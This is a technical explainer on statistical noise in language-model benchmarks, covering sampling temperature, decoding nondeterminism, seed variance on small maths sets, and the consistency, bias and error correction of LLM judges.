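On multiple-choice benchmarks where the model answers in its first token, a developer can use the probability of the correct option as the score. This removes the within-question variance and requires only one pass per question. It doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering.

### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

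Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, unless temperature 0 is what the developer wants to study, and gives a true-or-false test as an example. At temperature 1, the model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always picks the likelier answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is therefore 1/4 at either temperature. At temperature 0, the developer can also no longer reduce the error with more attempts, because each question gives the same result every time.

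The expected score stays at 50% in that example. In Miller's other example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, it rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0, because the model then always gets right the questions it usually got right before. The single-run variance falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, but the score no longer describes the model at the temperature people use.

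Real models' scores can change by more than that, and in the opposite direction. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in a software project. Each model used two scaffolds, which are programs that let it search files and run commands. The researchers ran every combination of model and scaffold ten times at the recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

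| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

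DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, so the first four rows compare a model before and after post-training. On R2E-Gym, the further training appears to raise the score by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures and lower it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. With ten runs on each side, the standard error from rerunning is below one point for each difference, too small to explain either result on these 500 tasks. A developer who chose temperature 0 to get a cleaner comparison would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

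The lowest and highest of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. For two agents that each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs has a 95% range of about ±4.2 points, so a lead of two or three points from one run each is well within that range.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Greedy decoding has no random draw, so the standard deviations in the right-hand column should all be zero. In fact, none is lower than its counterpart at the recommended temperature. (Bjarnason and colleagues say in their abstract that standard deviations exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is true of three of the six configurations. With ten runs, each of these figures is uncertain by about a quarter, so there isn't good evidence that temperature 0 makes the variation worse.)

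One cause is that computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Every token score in a language model comes from a long series of such sums. A graphics processor splits the sums among many parallel units, and the split can depend on the type of processor and on the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles at once. A fixed seed doesn't control any of these. On a shared server, the batch size depends on what other users are sending. Even on a private machine, it can vary during a run. The Jais 3 developers, for example, set a nominal batch size, but this is only an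 upper bound, and the serving software decides the actual batches according to the available memory.

Bjarnason and colleagues cite two works from 2025 that traced nondeterminism at temperature 0 to rounding, hardware and batch size: *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Yuan and colleagues, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab.

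These tiny errors usually make no difference, because the most likely token leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the text so far, so one changed token can alter the rest of the output. In two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from the Django web framework, the first 93 tokens were identical. The next words were "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and eventually inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

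Temperature 0 delays the point where repeated runs diverge but doesn't prevent divergence. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. Attempts in this experiment averaged about 31 tool calls, so two runs that split at token 56 have nearly the whole attempt left to diverge further. Agent runs can also vary because the tools may respond differently or at a different speed, a source of variation that ordinary question answering lacks.

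Greedy decoding is much closer to repeatable on tasks with shorter answers. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) made three runs of a model that interprets images and video, at temperature 0 and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On the five tasks they checked, the standard deviation across runs was between 0.09 and 0.42 points. For the task of verifying events in 163 clips, it was 0.31 points, about what a single changed answer would produce, while the 95% interval for the choice of clips was ±7.6 points. Bhat and colleagues warn against using the repeat runs to decide whether two models differ, because those runs leave out this larger source of error.

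Serving software can make greedy decoding more repeatable by adding numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, or by storing more digits so that rounding errors decide fewer near-ties. These remedies make the software slower or use more memory. Exact repeatability helps with finding bugs and auditing a published score, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability, because a run that always gives the same result is still only one attempt at each question.

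### Twenty runs on thirty problems

Decoding noise can be large on small mathematics benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues took nine open reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, and ran each with 20 seeds on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). Their standard settings were a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

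The paper describes the result as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds, which can't be right as stated. The standard error for right-or-wrong answers is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 9.1 points for 30 independent answers and 7.9 for the 40 AMC problems. In the paper's table of results from ten seeds, no standard deviation on AIME 2024 exceeds 8.9, and those for the nine models in this experiment lie between 3.2 and 7.7. The 15 points are probably a difference between runs, since twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15 points from lowest to highest.

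Single runs are still unreliable with the corrected figure. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the difference between two models with one run each has a 95% range of ±14 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that averages became much more stable by about ten runs, and they recommend at least ten for benchmarks this small.

They then varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Varying top-p in the same way moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but made scores less stable, while higher top-p values generally improved scores without making them less stable. They recommend using the best settings for each model instead of one setting for all.

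That advice is reasonable, but it inflates scores if developers choose the settings on the same questions they report. Suppose temperature had no effect and individual runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If a developer averaged ten runs at each of eleven temperatures, we would expect the highest average to exceed the true score by about 2.4 points through chance alone. Tuning one model this way and running a competitor at its default settings would give the tuned model that advantage. Choosing the temperature on other questions avoids the problem.

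The researchers also evaluated the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors and memory. On AIME 2024, results differed between clusters by up to 8 points for a model from the OpenRS series and by up to 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute these gaps to hardware and low-level software, but chance probably accounts for a good part of them. If each cluster's result is an average of ten runs, the paper's default for this benchmark, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 to 5 points even on identical machines.

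The same caution applies to their comparison of two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, with three seeds each. One model scored 26.6% with both programs. The second model scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, but with only three runs on 30 problems, that gap could be due to chance.

### Rechecking published gains from reinforcement learning

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models on one type of rented machine, with one evaluation program and suitable settings for each model. They used ten seeds for the AIME and AMC benchmarks and three seeds for three larger mathematics benchmarks. Many of the models came from groups that had started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and reported improvements from reinforcement learning. In the new evaluation, that starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025.

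The ± figures in the paper's results are standard deviations of single runs, so treating them as the uncertainty of the averages overstates that uncertainty. For two averages of ten runs, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(sd_A^2 + sd_B^2)/10}$. The 95% intervals below use this formula and the published figures, and they account only for variation from decoding.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
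|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 ± 4.8 | −1.0 ± 4.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 ± 5.6 | +0.4 ± 4.7 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 ± 4.1 | +2.4 ± 5.2 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 ± 4.7 | +1.7 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 4.5 | +1.7 ± 5.1 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 4.0 | +4.7 ± 4.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 5.1 | +8.0 ± 4.2 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none of those gains appear here. Chance variation in decoding is unlikely to explain the difference. According to the settings Hochlehnert and colleagues collected, the original AIME scores were averages of 32 answers per problem, which leaves an error of only about a point. Something else must have differed, perhaps how the developers measured the starting model.

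The paper concludes that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. Judging by the intervals, however, STILL-3 and FastCuRL also gained more on AIME 2024 than decoding noise would explain, and FastCuRL narrowly did so on AIME 2025 as well. The researchers use a chart at the start of the paper to argue that the gains fall within the range of single runs of the starting model, but that test is too strict for averages of ten runs.

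Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as overfitting, meaning that training had adapted the models to the older problems or ones like them. They found the same pattern in models trained from a different starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of these, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 on AIME 2025, although it also gained 15 points on MATH500. Overfitting is plausible, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and all the models were tested on the same ones. If the 2024 set contained several problems that this kind of training helps with, every model would show the pattern without overfitting.

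Some differences between models were far too large for variation between evaluation runs to matter. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on written-out solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the standard instruction-tuned model, and its lead on AIME 2025 was just as big. All of these results support claims only about the specific checkpoints tested, because nobody retrained the models.

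### Why some scores hardly move

The Jais 3 developers found much less variation. They ran each of their six models three times on each Arabic benchmark, changing only the seed, and report that almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point between runs. This seems to refer to standard deviations, since 126 of the 142 entries in their table have one below 1 point. Three runs with a standard deviation of 1 point typically span 1.7 points. The developers used each model's recommended sampling settings rather than temperature 0, and made only the judges decode greedily, so that judging would add little further variation.

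Most of the difference from the other two experiments comes from the number of questions. For a model with average accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the run-to-run standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ if the answers are independent. It reaches that maximum only if the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly. The next table compares this maximum with measured values. The Jais 3 rows are averages over the models tested, with question counts from before the developers removed some faulty items.

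| Benchmark | Questions | Model | Ceiling (points) | Measured (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| AA-LCR-Ar (long documents) | 100 | Jais 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| AraDiCE-Culture | 180 | Jais 3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| IFEval-Ar | 404 | Jais 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH500 | 500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 1.6 | 0.3 |
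| ArabicMMLU | 14,455 | Jais 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A standard deviation of 1 point would be nearly impossible on the many Jais 3 benchmarks that have thousands of questions. The headline figure of almost 90% therefore reflects the choice of benchmarks as much as the models. On the 100 questions of AA-LCR-Ar, one Jais 3 model had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, in the same range as the AIME results.

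The remaining difference comes from the task. SWE-bench Verified and MATH500 both have 500 questions, but the measured values are 1.5 and 0.3. DeepSeek's model scores 85% on MATH500 and presumably solves most of the same problems every time, leaving few that it solves on some attempts but not others. DeepSWE-preview had mixed results on many more tasks. In five attempts on R2E-Gym, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time and 47.1% never, leaving 37.4% with mixed results. With the stronger Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the mixed share was 27.1%. Attempts with many steps give small differences more chances to change the outcome, so agent benchmarks will probably stay closer to the ceiling than short questions do.

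Standard deviations estimated from three runs are imprecise, since the true value could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. The averages over six Jais 3 models are more reliable than any single entry, and the value of 0.3 for MATH500 is rough.

The ceiling is also a quick check on other people's error bars. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 51.7 ± 5.5 on MATH500, where the ceiling is 2.2 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project scored 12.0 ± 6.5, where the ceiling is 1.5 points. Even with three runs, independent draws would very rarely produce standard deviations that high. Something must have affected many answers in the same run, such as a fault in running the model or extracting its answers. A developer who sees a standard deviation above the ceiling should look for such a cause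 before averaging the runs.

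## Measuring the judge's share of the error on chat benchmarks

On chat benchmarks, the judge adds its own error. Part of this error is inconsistency, which evaluators can measure by running the judge several times on the same answers. A judge can also be wrong in the same direction every time, for example by favouring long answers. Repeated runs don't reveal that error because it affects all of them.

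### From verdicts to a score

The MT-Bench score is the average of the judge's marks. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a win over the reference model's answer counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, and the average is the win rate. The reference for AlpacaEval 2 is gpt-4-1106-preview, OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4. The first version of Arena-Hard uses gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version. A model with 270 wins, 20 ties and 210 losses on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts has a win rate of 56%. One percentage point of win rate equals five verdicts on Arena-Hard and about eight on AlpacaEval 2.

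The judge compares each tested model only with the reference, so the gap between two tested models is the difference between their win rates against it. If both models beat an old reference on nearly every prompt, the verdicts contain little information about which of the two is better.

AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which its official leaderboard uses for ranking. The developers added this measure because judges tended to favour long answers. They fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict the judge's choice partly from the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the rate this regression predicts for answers of equal length. The adjustment changes the overall win rate but not the individual verdicts. A row labelled only "AlpacaEval 2" could contain either win rate.

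Arena-Hard reports 95% intervals computed by bootstrapping the recorded verdicts. These intervals account for the choice of prompts and the randomness in the recorded answers and verdicts. But every resample uses verdicts from the same judge, so the intervals don't include error from the choice of judge.

### How often a judge contradicts itself

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how consistent judges are on all three benchmarks. Ten models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba answered every prompt once. Four judges then evaluated these saved answers ten times each at temperature 0, so any change between runs came from the judge. (Repeated runs at temperature 0 can differ because of rounding and batching on shared servers.)

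Ayyagari's flip rate is the probability that two runs of the judge give different verdicts on the same comparison. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If $a$ of the ten runs favour one answer and the rest favour the other, the flip rate for that comparison is

$$\frac{a(10-a)}{45}.$$

A comparison's flip rate is 20% if one run out of ten disagrees with the rest, and 56% if the runs split evenly. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a flip. The benchmark's flip rate is the average over all comparisons. MT-Bench has no pairwise verdicts, so Ayyagari counted how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher on a question.

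| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (first turn) | Average MT-Bench mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

Most verdicts never changed between runs. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. For the other judges, two runs disagreed between 34% and 40% of the time on the comparisons where their verdicts changed. The judges therefore differed mainly in how many comparisons they were inconsistent on, and much less in how often their runs disagreed on those comparisons.

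The ranking of the judges is less certain than the finding that their verdicts flip. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not disable caching, which can return a stored verdict instead of a new one. The true flip rates could therefore be higher, and caching may account for some of Haiku's consistency. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, which could have made it more or less stable than usual. The MT-Bench column leaves out the second-turn questions because the judges saw them without the first turn, and flip rates on them were higher.

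### What repeat noise does to a score

A judge that changes 5% of its verdicts doesn't change a benchmark score by 5 points, because some flips help the model and others hurt it. The flip rate gives an upper limit on the variation that remains. Two verdicts on the same comparison differ by at most 1, so the average squared difference between them is at most the flip rate $f$. The variance of a single verdict is half the average squared difference. If the flips on $n$ prompts are independent, the standard deviation of the score between runs of the judge is at most

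$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}.$$

For Gemini on Arena-Hard, the judge's inconsistency contributes a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.0494/1000}$, or 0.7 points. The full standard error of a win rate near 50% on 500 prompts is about 2.2 points, so the judge's inconsistency accounts for at most a tenth of the variance. For Haiku, the limit is 0.1 points.

Even so, 0.7 points matters when two scores are close. If both models' scores have that standard deviation, judging their answers again changes the gap by up to about 2 points in 95% of cases. Averaging five runs of the judge reduces this to 0.9 points. In Ayyagari's results, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. The formula implies that Gemini would reverse their order in about a third of repeated runs, and Gemini did so in four out of ten.

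No model changed from beating the reference to losing to it, and each judge put the same model first in all ten runs. Gemini also put the same models in the top three and top five every time. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, however, the top three on Arena-Hard contained different models in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Ayyagari then used a bootstrap to estimate how many of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the rankings were too close to separate. For each of 20,000 draws, Ayyagari resampled the prompts, used the same prompts for both models, and picked one of the ten recorded verdicts for each. A pair counted as separable if the two models kept their order in at least 95% of the draws. To find the judge's contribution, Ayyagari repeated the calculation with the prompts fixed, and again with the ten verdicts averaged. The table shows how many pairs were not separable.

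| Benchmark | Judge | Repeat noise only | Choice of prompts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Repeat noise was enough to leave the order of several pairs undecided, but the choice of prompts had already left nearly all of those pairs undecided. Repeat noise added another pair in only one of the seven rows. A perfectly consistent judge would therefore have left almost as many ranks undecided. The exact counts depend on how similar these ten models are.

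Ayyagari concludes that Arena-Hard gaps below 3 points and MT-Bench gaps below 0.2 are within the noise for these models. The Arena-Hard threshold is consistent with the table. The MT-Bench threshold has less support because the published bootstrap results cover only the two pairwise benchmarks.

### How many times to repeat a verdict

More repetitions are needed when the verdict on a particular question matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The answers were deliberately close in quality. A single verdict had an 86.6% probability of matching the majority of the 50. Taking a majority vote of three trials raised this to 90% on average, and eleven trials raised it to 95%.

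The averages combine questions that needed very different numbers of trials. On the 14 questions with the most stable verdicts, three trials were enough for 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and did not reach 95% even with 50. (The abstract reports 95% for 15 trials on difficult questions, but the detailed results report 90%.) More repetitions help little on such questions because the judge has hardly any preference to detect.

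Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that disagree with the majority. It averaged 13.6%. This figure isn't comparable with Ayyagari's. If 14% of verdicts disagree with the majority, two randomly chosen verdicts disagree about 24% of the time. The trials presented the answers in random order, so sensitivity to order may have caused some of the flips. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

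Yagubyan argues that 13.6 changed verdicts per 100 questions could reverse rankings between models up to ten points apart. That would require most of the changes to go in the same direction. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation of a 100-question win rate is at most 3.4 points, and with 805 prompts it is at most 1.2 points. A developer who only wants a more precise benchmark score doesn't need eleven verdicts per prompt. After a few repetitions, new prompts are a better use of the budget.

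### Changing the judge or its instructions

Ayyagari compared the judges' rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. If there are no ties, the share in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$. Ten models form 45 pairs, which gives these approximate counts:

| Judges | Opposite orders on Arena-Hard | Opposite orders on AlpacaEval 2 |
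|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 45 | not completed |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 45 | not completed |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 45 | not completed |

Gemini disagreed with the two Sonnet judges on 18% and 29% of pairs on Arena-Hard. These figures may overstate disagreement in normal use because Ayyagari limited answers to 2,048 tokens. The limit cut off about 13% of answers on Arena-Hard but very few on AlpacaEval 2, and judges may differ in how harshly they mark an unfinished answer. On AlpacaEval 2, the judges disagreed on only 2% to 7% of pairs.

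Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings that seemed likely in advance, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten Gemini runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Ayyagari chose these orderings by hand, so eight out of 15 isn't an estimate of how many published comparisons would hold under a different judge.

The judge's instructions can also affect which kind of error it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges with three levels of prompt detail. In one task, the judges checked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam against the reference answers. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and more detailed prompts hardly changed that. But with the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52.4% for the longest.

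At 96.5% accuracy, the shortest prompt would raise a model's score by about 2.2 points and the longest by about 0.2. Rewriting the judge's instructions could therefore lower a reported score by two points without changing a single answer. (The accuracy figure itself may be somewhat flattering, because the correct labels came partly from the judges' own majority votes.)

The same researchers asked the judges to rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all the ratings to a 1-to-7 scale. Changing only the rating scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The largest shifts came from a scale of −3 to 3 for toxicity, perhaps because the judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Longer prompts reduced the problem. These were ratings of single sentences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to MT-Bench, but the results are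 a reason to keep the benchmark's original scale and wording.

Yagubyan found that switching between two prompts with the same meaning changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, given how close the answers were.

### What happens when a judge version disappears

Developers can keep using the same version of a judge only while its provider offers it. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

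As judges of the same MT-Bench answers, Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 8.33 and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. New models added to an existing table after a switch from 4.5 to 4.6 would be at a disadvantage of about 0.7 points, which is several times larger than many gaps between models. Subtracting 0.7 from the old scores wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the two versions also ordered five of the 45 model pairs differently on Arena-Hard.

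The old scores become comparable again only if someone runs the new judge on the old models' answers. This takes little work if the developer saved the answers. Otherwise, someone has to generate new ones, and if a model is no longer available, no one can update its old score. Retiring a reference model causes less of a problem, because evaluators can keep using its saved answers.

### Length, position and self-preference

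Controlling for answer length can reverse which of two models wins. In Ayyagari's data, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote answers about 43% shorter than those of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and all three judges with complete AlpacaEval 2 results preferred Qwen3-235B on raw win rates. When Ayyagari used only prompts where the tested model's answer and the reference were of similar length, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5. The winner under length control depended on the judge and on the method of adjustment. In another pair, Qwen3-Next-80B beat Qwen3-235B with and without length control, so its longer answers don't explain that win. Most of the study's AlpacaEval rankings use raw win rates, so length control could change some of them.

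*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for every judge). This is weak evidence that length bias has gone away. A simple correlation can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, and it could be near zero for a judge that favours long answers in some comparisons and short ones in others. A developer whose post-training makes answers longer should still check both win rates.

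Position bias means that a judge favours an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of one position was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two judges also gave nearly the same verdicts when comparisons were repeated, so a low flip rate does not show that a judge is unbiased.

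Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the effect of answer order. Ayyagari's main experiment always showed the reference answer first, which could have raised or lowered every win rate. For two tested models of similar quality, most of this shift would cancel when one win rate is subtracted from the other. A pilot experiment that reversed the order found the same winner and nearly the same flip rates, but its two models were far apart in quality, and order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

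Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own answers or those of related models. It is hard to prove because those answers may deserve high ratings. On Arena-Hard, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Ayyagari notes that this fits self-preference but could also come from the unfinished answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong answers it had accepted. Since another Gemini model wrote all of the answers in that test, either favouritism or general leniency could explain the result. Using judges from several companies makes either problem less important. In the sentence-rating tasks, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

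### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If people have labelled some of the answers, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. The method uses the judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, which is the probability that it accepts an answer people consider correct, and its specificity, $q_0$, which is the probability that it rejects an answer people consider incorrect. It also works for win rates without ties, where "correct" means that people prefer the answer to the reference.

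Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers. The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the correct answers and $1-q_0$ of the incorrect ones, so the expected raw score is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ and using the observed raw score $\hat p$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.6. A model with a true rate of 60% gets a raw score of 66.0%, and a model with 62% gets 67.2%, so the true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.2 points. Detecting it takes almost three times as many prompts as with a perfect judge, if the noise in the verdicts is the same.

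A denominator of 0.6 is realistic for chat benchmarks. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons where the expert had a preference. If their errors were equally common in both directions, the denominator would be between 0.58 and 0.70.

Judge error rates that differ between models are a more serious problem than shrinking gaps, because they can make equally good models appear different. Suppose two models each answer 60% of prompts correctly, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.70 for one model but 0.65 for the other, perhaps because the second model's wrong answers are longer and more persuasive. The raw scores are then 66% and 68%, a false gap of 2 points. More prompts would narrow the confidence interval around this gap, and rerunning the judge would reproduce it.

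The corrected score also needs a wider interval, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Write $s_p$, $s_0$ and $s_1$ for the standard errors of the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each comes from the ordinary formula for a proportion. The sample size is the number of test answers for $s_p$, the number of labelled incorrect answers for $s_0$ and the number of labelled correct answers for $s_1$. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately

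$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{s_p^2 + (1-\hat\theta)^2 s_0^2 + \hat\theta^2 s_1^2}}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

and the 95% interval is roughly the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times this amount. (Lee and colleagues make small adjustments to the counts and the centre of the interval so that it works better with few labels.)

For a raw score of 66% on 805 prompts, the uncorrected interval is ±3.3 points. With 100 labelled answers of each type, the corrected score is 60% with an interval of ±10 points. Even with unlimited prompts, an interval of ±1 point would need about 7,000 labels of each type. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by starting with a small batch and then collecting more of whichever type contributes more uncertainty. Their method treats human labels as the truth, which is a strong assumption for chat answers because people often disagree about them.

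### Whether two models can share one set of human labels

Correcting two models' scores with judge error rates estimated on only one of them can make the comparison worse. Developers will be tempted to do this because labelling is expensive. The correction then divides the raw gap by a single denominator, so the false gap of 2 points in the earlier example would grow to 3.3. The correction enlarges the error because it treats the difference in specificity as a difference in quality.

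*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested shared labels on MMLU-Pro, where the true answers are known. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions in each subject to estimate the judges' error rates, and used only Qwen's labels for the shared correction.

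The study also included PPI++, a method that starts from the average human label $\bar Y$ on a sample of the model's own answers:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the judge's average score on the test answers and on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

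| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw judge scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
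| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

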